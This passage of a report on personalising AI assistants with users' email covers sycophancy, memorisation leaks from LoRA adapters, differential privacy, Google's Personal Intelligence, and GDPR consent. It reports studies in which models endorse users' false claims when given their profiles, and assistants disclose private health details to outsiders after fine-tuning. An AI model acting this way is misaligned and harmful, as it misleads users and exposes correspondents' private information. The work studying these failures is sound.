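| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

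For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain some of the difference. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar pattern with three memory systems. Models that used them were more sycophantic than models that received the plain chat history, and the step that extracts memories contributed substantially. Extraction may remove the context that showed a user's remark was tentative. Among other remedies, the paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation.

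The largest of these tests found a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users and counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing the user's profile just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile instead had little effect, which shows that the models were responding to the match between user and message. The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

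*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate across 18 models of 97% for sycophancy and 53% for irrelevant use of memories. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures show how models behave in the hardest cases, not how often users meet the problem. The everyday rate is still unknown and probably varies a great deal with the model and where the user's profile sits in the prompt.

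### Prompts and training

All these effects come from experiments that put personal information in the prompt, and none of them trained a model on a user's behavioural history. Akbulut and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, or richer sources such as email archives, could have different effects. A model trained to copy someone's past decisions isn't rewarded for pleasing them, so it might be less sycophantic than a model given their profile in the prompt. But it might also learn the person's opinions in a form that nobody can read or delete.

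The closest evidence comes from models trained on users' ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy on a 1–10 scale, and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend instead of a tool. Participants tended to prefer answers with these traits, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. But the figures combine results from the per-user model and the model trained on everyone's ratings, so they do not show that individual training adds to the problem.

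The choice of reward can also affect how often an assistant agrees with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness, and compared it with versions whose judges rewarded the opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher in the model rewarded for values such as supportiveness. An assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could also become too agreeable if its user accepts flattering ones more often.

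### Habits that people want to leave

Training an assistant on past choices may also make it harder for people to break habits they want to leave behind. For example, an office manager who has answered email late at night for years may now want to stop. An assistant trained on that history might still have drafts ready at 11 p.m., and each one the manager sends strengthens its prediction that the manager will want drafts the next night.

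Parts of this argument have support. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that recommender systems can shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them. PRISK's narrowing scores show that an assistant given personal information can leave useful options out of its answer, and people rarely choose options they do not see. But the scores don't measure what people went on to choose. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether a personalised assistant made a habit harder to break.

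The usual reply is that users can state their goals and edit their profiles. The manager could write "I no longer answer email after 8 p.m.", and the assistant could hold its drafts until morning. Models do respond to such statements. When the PRISK researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. The same tendency to follow the user produced the sycophancy, but here it would serve the user's purpose.

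People seem willing to edit descriptions of their preferences. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of an ideal assistant from two years earlier, 46.8% made changes, mostly small ones, although nearly all said the descriptions still held. Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from what they deliberately told it than from what it inferred about them, rating these 74.2 and 52.5 on a 100-point scale. But they edited the descriptions because an experiment asked them to, and the descriptions covered how an AI should behave rather than how they wanted to live.

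The reversal test also did not include a conflict between a goal and a record, because the profile contained one preference and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. In the manager's case, the assistant would have to weigh the new rule against thousands of late replies. If those replies had been used to train a per-user adapter, editing the profile would not change the adapter's weights. Testing whether the goal or the record has more influence would require a trial with people who are trying to change a habit. Some would use an assistant that learns only from their history, others would use one that also receives their goal, and the researchers would check months later who had managed to change.

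## Whether a model trained on email reveals the email

An adapter trained on years of email may store parts of the emails as well as the habits of the person who answered them. A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone can make it reproduce that text. Researchers measure this risk in two main ways.

An exact-completion test gives a model the words that came just before a detail in a training text, such as a phone number, and checks whether the model reproduces that detail exactly. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports the results of this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the original training data of the Pythia models. The version with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them, and the smallest version, with 160 million, completed 2.7%.

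Membership inference tests whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training set. It works because fine-tuning raises the probability of the texts a model trains on more than that of similar texts. Let L be the fine-tuned model's average error per token (−log P) on a text, and L₀ the original model's. A simple score is

score = L₀ − L

Suppose fine-tuning cuts the model's error from 3.0 to 1.8 on an email in the training set, and from 3.0 to 2.6 on a similar email outside it. The scores are the drops in error, 1.2 and 0.4, and the higher score suggests that the email was in the training set. The AUC (or AUROC), which Mukherjee and Jiang used for email replies, measures how well such scores separate training texts from others. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even the fact that an email was in the training set can be sensitive. For example, someone with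 a copy of a recruiter's standard email could learn that the office manager had received one.

### Phone numbers in Enron emails

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used LoRA to fine-tune two small models on Enron emails. The training set had 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 different target emails that each contained a phone number. Of the targets, 1,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively. The researchers then gave the models the text before each number and counted a success only if the model produced every digit correctly.

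| Model | One copy of the email | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

A single copy was enough to expose a third or more of the numbers. Llama's small dip at four copies is within the margin of error. The probability a model assigned to its answer also separated right numbers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.91, so someone who didn't know the number could judge fairly well when to believe the model.

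Some of these rates may be too high. Enron's emails have been public for years, so some of the numbers may already have been in the original models' training data. The table also counts copies of an email, and a number from somebody's signature could have appeared in the background emails too. But both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might reveal more. When Al Sahili and colleagues tested models on passages from the models' original training data, chosen to be fairly easy to extract, the rate of exact completion rose from 20% for a model with 125 million parameters to 71% for one with six billion.

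The phone-number test requires knowing the words that lead up to the number, but models can reveal details with much less prompting. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J-6B, whose original training data included Enron emails, a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from those emails. Not all of these were necessarily memorised, because a model that has learned a company's address format could compose some of them from common names.

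### Repetition in a mailbox

Mailboxes contain a lot of repeated text. A correspondent who writes every week sends the same signature about 50 times a year. Replies often quote the whole thread, so in a thread of eight messages the first can appear eight times, the second seven times, and so on, for a total of 36 copies. Training usually goes through the data several times, so the model sees each copy more than once.

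Repetition only partly explains what a model memorises. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. The names they tested appeared in the records but not in the plans. A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B reproduced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The researchers suspect that context and usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. If so, a model may be less likely to reveal an email signature than the number of copies suggests.

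One experiment resembles email triage, in which a model reads correspondents' emails but learns to produce only a label. Given the 50 tokens before a name, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered only 15 different names each time. A model that learns labels therefore probably reveals less than one that learns to write the emails.

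### Two findings about LoRA

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, concluded that LoRA greatly reduces copying. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and had each model write 1,000 texts from only a start marker. They then used a plagiarism detector to check these texts for copied wording, paraphrases and reused ideas. When every training text appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50% after full fine-tuning but stayed close to zero with LoRA.

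Ran, He and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA-Leak* that fine-tuning with LoRA still leaks which examples were in the training data. They trained Llama-2-7B on 8,000 medical exam questions for three passes, then tried to tell 512 of these from 512 questions outside the training set. The simple score described above reached an AUC of 0.609. A refined version, based on the tokens the models gave the lowest probabilities, reached 0.775. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1.

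These results are compatible because the tests start from different information and look for different things.

| Test | What the tester starts with | What counts as a leak | Result with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | A start marker | The model's text resembles any training text | Almost none, even with 20 copies |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | The real words before a phone number | The model gives the exact number | 33.5–94.4% of numbers |
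| Ran and colleagues | A complete text and the weights of both models | The tester can tell that the text was in the training set | AUC of 0.775 |

Wang and Li's result is good evidence that a LoRA-trained assistant will rarely recite old emails unprompted. It doesn't show much about what someone could extract if they already knew part of an email, because a phone number that appears only after one particular sentence is unlikely to turn up in 1,000 texts written from scratch. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more. Ran and colleagues' test recovers no text, so their AUC does not mean that they recovered 77.5% of the questions.

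Membership can be even easier to detect for emails. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B on Enron emails with LoRA. Their membership test, which compared the model with a second one trained on similar emails, reached an AUC of 1.00. Comparing it with the original model instead, as a stranger might have to, still gave 0.97.

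### Who could exploit a leak

If only the owner uses the model, even an exact reproduction of an email reveals nothing that isn't already in their mailbox. The risk begins when someone else obtains the adapter or reads the model's output.

An employer might pass a departing manager's adapter to the next manager, who could come across details from private messages. Some personalisation methods build a new user's adapter by merging adapters that other people have shared. *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (2025) warns that direct access to the shared adapters could expose their owners' data. Merging does not reliably hide that data either, since *PermDoRA* (2026) found the ordinary way of merging adapters "uniformly vulnerable" to membership inference.

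A thief with the owner's laptop would have the adapter and could download the public base model, which is the access Ran and colleagues assume. But a thief who can open the adapter can probably open the mailbox too. The adapter adds most to the risk when the mailbox is better protected than the adapter, or when the owner has deleted emails since training.

A provider that trains the adapter on its own servers has already handled the emails, and some of its staff may be able to read them. If the provider later deletes the emails but keeps the adapter, staff or intruders could still test the adapter for memorised text. Ran and colleagues note that commercial services usually withhold the token probabilities that their method needs, so ordinary customers of a hosted model have less information for such tests.

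An assistant that writes to outsiders can reveal information to people who have no access to the model. Suppose Priya emails her colleague Sam that she will be away for an operation. Sam's assistant then tells Tom, the desk supplier, that Priya cannot sign for the delivery because she is having surgery. This can happen even if the model has not memorised Priya's email, because retrieval may have placed it in the prompt. The assistant misjudged what to share with Tom, and fine-tuning can make such mistakes more common.

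In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 3,000 invented office tasks in which the assistant freely used any information it could reach. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios about what to disclose to whom. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. When the training examples showed an assistant that asked before looking in emails or files, accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Training on ordinary conversations about feelings lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 24.3%, and adding irrelevant personal details to those conversations increased the drop to 33.3%. Scores on a general safety test hardly changed, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

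Placing up to 256 examples of the free-handed behaviour in the prompt had no significant effect. This favours retrieval over training for an assistant that sends emails without review. However, Goel and colleagues did not train on a real mailbox, which would also contain many examples of its owner's discretion. Those examples might reduce the harm.

### Keeping emails on the device and removing duplicates

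Training on the user's own device, as Panza can, keeps the emails away from the provider but limits the size of the model. Ran and colleagues report that training a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA takes 16 GB of memory, or 6 GB with compression. Local training does not change what the adapter memorises, so it gives no protection once someone copies the adapter or receives an email it generated.

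Removing signatures and quoted threads takes little effort and should help. In the Enron experiment, going from five copies to one would cut the share of exposed numbers from 73.6% to 33.5% for Llama and from 94.4% to 44.8% for Qwen. That would still be a serious leak. Removing quoted threads also takes away context, and a reply such as "Yes, the second option" makes little sense without the message it quotes.

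A developer can also replace sensitive details before training. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that puts labelled placeholders in a user's text before uploading it and keeps the originals on the device. An email assistant could learn to write "call me on [phone number]" and look up the number when needed. But the system has to recognise every sensitive detail, and the surrounding words may still show whom an email is about.

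### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one part of the training data can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one protected unit, such as a single email. A training method M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one email can make any result at most 11% more likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the limit is a factor of almost 3,000, which is a weak guarantee, though the actual protection may be stronger. Marek and colleagues measured the actual protection in their Enron models.

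| Protection | e^ε | AUC, compared with a similarly trained model | AUC, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ε = 8 | 2,981 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Training provides this protection by capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise. The noise in the averaged update is proportional to Cσ/B, where C is the cap, σ sets the noise level and B is the number of examples in the batch, so larger batches reduce the noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that the method generally needs large datasets too. Panza's users had only a few hundred emails each.

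In Ran and colleagues' tests, differential privacy brought the AUC down to about 0.5 but made training 7 to 31 times slower. The model's error on unseen news articles also rose, from 1.10 to 1.22 at ε = 10 and to 1.97 at ε = 0.1. Szep and colleagues found training with differential privacy unstable, although it cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60% in their hospital data. A less demanding option is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training. At a rate of 95%, it lowered Ran and colleagues' AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

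Protecting each email separately also gives weaker protection to facts that repeat across emails. By the standard conversion that Lin and colleagues give, the guarantee for a fact that appears in k records weakens from ε to kε. If ε is 0.1 for each email, a signature that appears in 50 of them has an ε of 5, and the limit rises from a factor of 1.11 to a factor of 148.

One remedy is to protect everything that one user contributed, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends whenever possible. This makes sense for a model trained on thousands of people's data, where no single person needs to have much influence. An assistant trained on one mailbox has only one user, so D′ would be a completely different mailbox. The guarantee would require the assistant to behave almost the same no matter whose emails it learned from. If ε is 0.1 and training on Sam's mailbox produces a model that ignores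 a recruiter's email 90% of the time, a model trained on anyone else's mailbox would have to ignore it at least 89% of the time. A wrong-user control would find almost no personalisation. Lin and colleagues write that removing the only user "eliminates the personalization target itself".

Protecting the correspondents is more practical. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, point out that an email can contain its recipients' secrets as well as its sender's, as when Alice asks Bob how he is recovering from surgery. Their definition protects the content of every email a person sent or received. To meet it, they train on a selection of emails in which each person appears at most a fixed number of times.

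The cap on emails per person was designed for data from many users. In a single mailbox, the owner sends or receives every email, so a developer would have to leave the owner out of the count and protect only the others. The cap would also remove most emails from the people who write most often, whose emails the assistant most needs to learn to handle.

### Deleting what a model has learned

Deletion is simplest when all the personal information is in one place. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) keep everything learned about a user in a folder of 2–5 MB, including a small personal adapter, and never train the shared weights on that user's data. Deleting the folder removes the user's influence without retraining. The researchers compared the model's output without the folder with that of a model that had never been personalised, and the two were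 close enough in 82–89% of tests. The remaining differences probably came from random variation in the generated text, since the personal files played no part in it. Personalisation is weaker in this design because the adapter has to stay small. The researchers tested it on only four invented users.

Nobody can reliably remove a single email from an adapter, so if a correspondent asks for this, perhaps under a legal right to erasure, the owner has to retrain the adapter without that email. This takes about an hour for a system like Panza, which is far more practical than retraining a large model shared by millions of people. Other methods try to make an existing model forget particular details. Szep and colleagues found that one of these reduced leaks more consistently than differential privacy did, but such methods do not guarantee that the information is gone.

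Deleting an email and the adapter trained on it may still leave other copies of its information. Lin and colleagues warn that information can survive in summaries and other material derived from a deleted record. It could also survive in a replacement adapter. Chen and colleagues moved a personal adapter to a new phone model by training its replacement on the old adapter's predictions. An email deleted after such a transfer could still influence the new adapter, even though that adapter never trained on the email itself. Deleting an email completely therefore requires a record of the adapters, summaries and backups derived from it.

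## Google's Personal Intelligence and access to the inbox

On 14 January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature of its Gemini chatbot that looks things up in a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data when that data might help with a request. It trains no adapter on anyone's mail. At first Google offered it only to paying subscribers in the United States with personal accounts, so an office manager could connect their own Gmail but not a company mailbox. Eight days later, Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026) reported that the feature was also coming to Google's search engine. There it works in AI Mode, which answers questions conversationally.

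### Buying tyres for a minivan

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, described queuing at a tyre shop and realising he didn't know the tyre size for his family's 2019 Honda minivan.

1. He asked Gemini, which found the size. Any chatbot could have done this, as he points out.
2. Gemini suggested one tyre for daily driving and another for all weather conditions. It referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos.
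3. It listed ratings and prices for each.
4. At the counter he needed his number plate, and Gemini read it from a photo.
5. Gemini also searched Gmail to help identify the van's trim, meaning the exact version of the model.

Personal Intelligence relies mostly on retrieval. Google says Gemini first checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. According to the technology site Gizbot, in AI Mode the system then sends the model only the relevant emails or photos.

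Google also prepares some profile-like information. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, as it stood in June 2026, describes "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people around them. For example, Google can link a user's face to the places and times of their photos to infer where they have been and what interests them. Eligible users can read, edit and delete a summary of what Gemini has learned about them.

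Gemini only had to find Woodward's number plate and his vehicle's trim. His history affected a recommendation only in the tyre suggestion, which drew on where the family had driven, not on how he chooses tyres. Receipts for earlier sets might have shown whether he pays more for tyres that last or buys the cheapest, but he mentions none. His story is also a single success that an executive chose for the product's launch, so it doesn't show how often such suggestions are good.

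### What Google trains on

Woodward writes that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google instead trains it on limited information, such as users' prompts and the model's responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. In his example, Gemini uses the photo of the number plate to answer the question but is not trained on it. The training is meant to teach Gemini that it can find a number plate when asked, without teaching it Woodward's number.

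The skill goes into weights that all users share. If many people ask for their number plates, Gemini can get better at finding number plates for everyone, but its weights are no more suited to Woodward than to anybody else. An adapter trained on an office manager's mailbox could learn a habit such as answering suppliers' emails about delivery dates but never those about price lists. To follow the same habit, Personal Intelligence would need either a stored insight describing it or enough retrieved emails to detect it, along with evidence of which ones the manager had answered. Google's examples of insights are interests, relationships and places, which are facts about a person rather than judgements the person makes about email.

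The word "directly" also allows more training on personal content than the launch post suggests. Gemini may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails to answer a prompt, and Google trains its models on these too. Google says that when an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". A complete email can therefore enter the training data if Gemini used it to answer a prompt, but the rest of the inbox does not.

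Google takes steps to reduce the personal information in this material or applies techniques such as differential privacy, except when dealing with abuse or harm. It doesn't give an error rate for the filtering on its help pages. It asks users there not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want Google to use for training. This advice is hard to follow with a mailbox because users can't control what other people send them.

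Different rules apply to the Gemini tools inside Gmail, such as the one that summarises long emails. In *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), Google promises that these tools process only what the user asks for and do not keep the data afterwards. Google also says more broadly in the post that it doesn't train Gemini on personal emails. That statement is misleading if applied to Personal Intelligence, because asking the Gemini app about an email can put an excerpt of it into the training data, while summarising the same email inside Gmail does not.

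### Golf photos and old emails

Woodward warns that Gemini may misinterpret a user's records. For example, it might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user dislikes it and is there because their son plays.

More photos would not fix this mistake. If golfers' parents take as many pictures of golf courses as golfers do, Gemini can't tell them apart by counting pictures. It would need another kind of evidence, such as who is holding the club or whose name is on the receipt for lessons.

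Woodward suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf". This corrects the mistake but doesn't explain the photos, so Gemini might fail to mention a junior tournament that the parent would want to know about. "My son plays golf, but I don't" would be a better correction. The user also has to notice the mistake first, and it is easier to spot an unwanted golf resort in a list of holidays than a good holiday that Gemini left out to make room for it.

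Gemini may also rely on outdated information. Woodward writes that it may struggle with changes in relationships, such as a divorce, and Google warns that it may use an older email when a more recent one exists. Two bookings for the same hotel are hard to tell apart in a search by meaning, even if the second replaced the first. Gemini is meant to show which sources it used, which helps a user catch an outdated booking. Google says that Gemini is also meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health, though it will discuss these subjects if asked.

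Woodward also mentions "over-personalization", where the model connects unrelated topics. Users can regenerate an answer without personalisation and compare the two, which they normally cannot do.

### Human review and retention

Employees and contractors read some of the chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers check whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for training. For connected apps, they can see summaries and excerpts of emails, and sometimes a whole short email. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

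How long Google keeps a chat depends mainly on a setting called Keep activity.

| Kind of chat | Does Google train on it? | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep activity on | Yes | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Keep activity on, and a reviewer has read the chat | Yes | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Keep activity off | Only if the user sends feedback | 72 hours, or up to three years for reviewed feedback |
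| Temporary chat | No | 72 hours |

Only the first two rows apply to connected email, because Gemini can't connect to Gmail when Keep activity is off. Temporary chats don't avoid this restriction, since they work without personalisation. A user who wants Gemini to draw on their inbox must therefore leave Keep activity on, which allows training and human review. They can delete each chat afterwards, which prevents future use for training unless a reviewer has already read it.

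Suppose Priya writes to Sam's personal Gmail address, "Surgery on Tuesday, home by Friday," and Sam asks Gemini which friends are free at the weekend. Priya's message is so short that the "summary" Gemini uses may be the message itself. The chat stays in Sam's activity for 18 months by default, even if Sam deletes the email. If a reviewer has read a copy of the chat, Google can keep that copy for up to three years, no longer linked to Sam's account, even if Sam deletes the chat. Priya has no setting to control any of this. Whether Sam's permission is legally sufficient is a separate question.

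Disconnecting Gmail stops Gemini from looking up new emails, but it leaves earlier chats and anything they quote in place. Google also says that Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the deletion of an email. Personal data is still easier to remove from this design than from an adapter, but disconnecting Gmail and deleting data are separate actions.

### The advertising rule of October 2026

When Personal Intelligence launched, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. A version effective 16 October 2026 added an exception. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) shows the old and new sentences side by side. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, identifies two related changes.

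| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ads based on Drive, Gmail or Photos | None | None, except when the user has opened this content to another Google service that carries personalised ads |
| Search's use of connected data | No such statement | Search may process some of it to personalise content, including ads |
| What personalised ads reflect | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

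The exception affects people who have connected their data to such a service, Google's own example being Personal Intelligence. The old rule still applies to people who have connected nothing. One connection to Search gives AI Mode, Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels, Translate and the Discover feed access to the data. Drive appears in the new rule, but on 1 November users could not yet connect it to Search.

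Google said on 26 October that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and promised to tell users clearly if that changed. Ghedin's claim that sharing content with either Gemini or AI Mode makes it available for ads therefore seems too broad for the Gemini app. For now, inbox content appears to become available for ads mainly through Search.

Google says that connecting apps is optional, that advertisers do not get access to the inbox or photo library, and that it does not personalise ads using sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation. It also says that ads will not be based "directly" on the inbox. But on its help page for Search, Google says the service may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". As with training, the word "directly" rules out using the inbox as a whole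 while still allowing Google to use information its systems take from it.

Suppose a user asks AI Mode where to eat near their hotel. The system finds the booking in Gmail, works out the neighbourhood and recommends restaurants there. Digital Trends, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026), points out that the email influences the answer, which then influences the ads. The user might see the same restaurant ad after typing the hotel's name into an ordinary search, but here they never typed it, so they have less reason to realise that an email influenced the ad.

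People who connected Gmail to Search early in the year did so under a policy that ruled out these ads. According to Fast Company Middle East, a Google spokesperson said before the change that the company wasn't using Gmail data for targeted ads "right now". The exception attracted little notice until a week after it took effect, when Sood (2026) described it on Android Authority in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*. Sood argues that someone may be happy for Google to use a booking to answer a question but not to choose ads. The connection setting doesn't let people allow one use without the other.

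Users can disconnect Gmail and Photos from Search in their Google Account, under the personalisation settings for Search services. Data already in their Search history may remain, and Google says it can still use that data to improve its services and train models unless they delete the history too.

### Instinct and the disconnected mailbox

A complaint about a smaller company shows why the difference between disconnecting and deleting matters. Instinct, a start-up legally named Spear Street Technology, offers an assistant that acts for its users, such as by booking rides or medical appointments. In August 2026 a user said the assistant had summarised their email after they disconnected the mailbox.

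This could happen in two ways. The assistant might still have had access to the mailbox, meaning the disconnection had failed, or it might have lost access and summarised copies it had already stored. Emails that arrived after the disconnection would distinguish the two, because they could appear in a summary only if the assistant still had access.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in a version dated 26 August, treats access and stored data separately. A user can revoke access to Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and related services) in the settings or by telling the assistant to disconnect. To remove information that Instinct has already collected from those services, the user can request its deletion or delete their Instinct account. The policy does not guarantee that revoking access alone will make Instinct delete data it has already collected from old emails, though most people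 who disconnect a mailbox would probably expect that.

Instinct's rules on training are stricter than Google's for Gmail data, but looser for much other data. Instinct promises not to use information received from Google Workspace to train or improve AI models, or to serve ads. It also bars the AI companies that process this information for it from training on it. Google reserves the right to use excerpts of mail connected to its own products for both training and advertising. On paper, an inbox therefore has more protection from these uses when connected to Instinct than when connected to Google Search.

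Instinct trains on other information by default, including clicks, keystrokes and content from other connected accounts. That could include email from a provider other than Google, since the stricter promise names only Google Workspace. Users can opt out of future training, but Instinct may keep using models already trained on their data. It may also train on material flagged for safety review, even after a user opts out.

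## Consent from the user, the correspondents and the employer

Suppose Priya emails her friend Sam that she has thyroid cancer, and Sam offers to drive her to the hospital. Sam later wants to train an assistant on years of email, including this thread. Sam can agree to that, but the most sensitive facts in the thread are about Priya.

Who must legally consent depends mainly on who trains the model. If Sam, the user, trains it at home for private use, Sam's decision is normally enough in both the European Union and the United States. If a company trains it on its servers, Priya, who emailed Sam, has rights under EU law, and using the facts about her illness probably requires her explicit consent. In the US, whether she must consent depends on the state and on whether the company reads her email before or after it arrives. If the emails are in a work account, Sam's employer also has a say,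 and may keep the model after Sam leaves.

### On Sam's own computer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of information about identifiable people. Article 2 exempts "purely personal or household" activity, and the regulation's preamble gives private correspondence as an example. A model that a user trains on private mail, and uses only to answer private mail, should qualify. The GDPR would then not require the user to get the correspondents' consent or to inform them.

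The EU's Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer published a web page that mentioned a colleague's injured foot. The court held that the exemption did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the page. It also held that the injury counted as health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. Sam would therefore probably lose the exemption by posting the adapter online or using it for freelance work.

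The exemption fits the best argument that Sam's consent is enough, which is that people may already learn from their own mail. Sam remembers Priya's email and may respond better to the next friend with bad news because of it. Sam could also let a human secretary read the mailbox and learn how to answer it. Few people would expect Sam to ask Priya first, since anyone who sends an email knows the recipient can keep it and learn from it. If every correspondent had a veto, hundreds of people could decide how Sam uses Sam's own records.

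A model trained on Sam's email differs from Sam's own memory because other people can copy and question it. A stranger who wants to know about Priya's health has to ask Sam, who can refuse, but someone with a copy of the adapter can question it thousands of times without Sam knowing. A mailbox can also be copied, and it is easier to search, but people guard their mailboxes. Sam might share an adapter without realising what is in it, and it may retain details of Priya's illness after Sam has deleted her email. The comparison with human learning is convincing while the model stays with Sam, but becomes less so as more people get access to it.

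### On a provider's servers

The GDPR's household exemption protects the user but not a company that trains the model for them. If the company decides how and why to use the emails, it needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, of which three are plausible.

| Legal basis | Data about Sam | Ordinary data about Priya | Priya's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | If Sam agrees | If Priya agrees | If Priya agrees explicitly |
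| Contract with Sam | If the service requires the training | No, because Priya is not a party | No |
| Legitimate interest | If the company passes a three-step test | If the company passes the same test | Not sufficient alone |

Few companies will ask every correspondent for consent, so they are likely to rely on legitimate interest. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how the legal test for this applies to AI. First, the company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real, and developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the training must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. A regulator could ask whether retrieval, or training on emails with the names masked, would work as well.

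Third, the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, and Priya has a strong case because she wrote privately to a friend and may have no relationship with the company. The EDPB warns that describing the training in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can expect it, and Priya has no reason to read the policy of a service she doesn't use. The company could reply that it uses her email only to improve Sam's assistant. The EDPB considers it relevant whether data affects one user's service or everyone's, which favours a per-user adapter over a shared model.

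The GDPR has stricter rules for health data. Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned. If a correspondent mentions her health in an email, the user cannot give that consent for her. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but an email to one friend is not public.

In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which the EDPB quotes, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Most mailboxes contain emails that mention somebody's health, so on a literal reading of the ruling, a company would have to filter out those emails before training or get consent from everyone they describe.

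Some courts may be more lenient. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis and read the ban on processing sensitive data narrowly. But the case was an urgent proceeding about public posts, and people expect far more privacy in an email to a friend.

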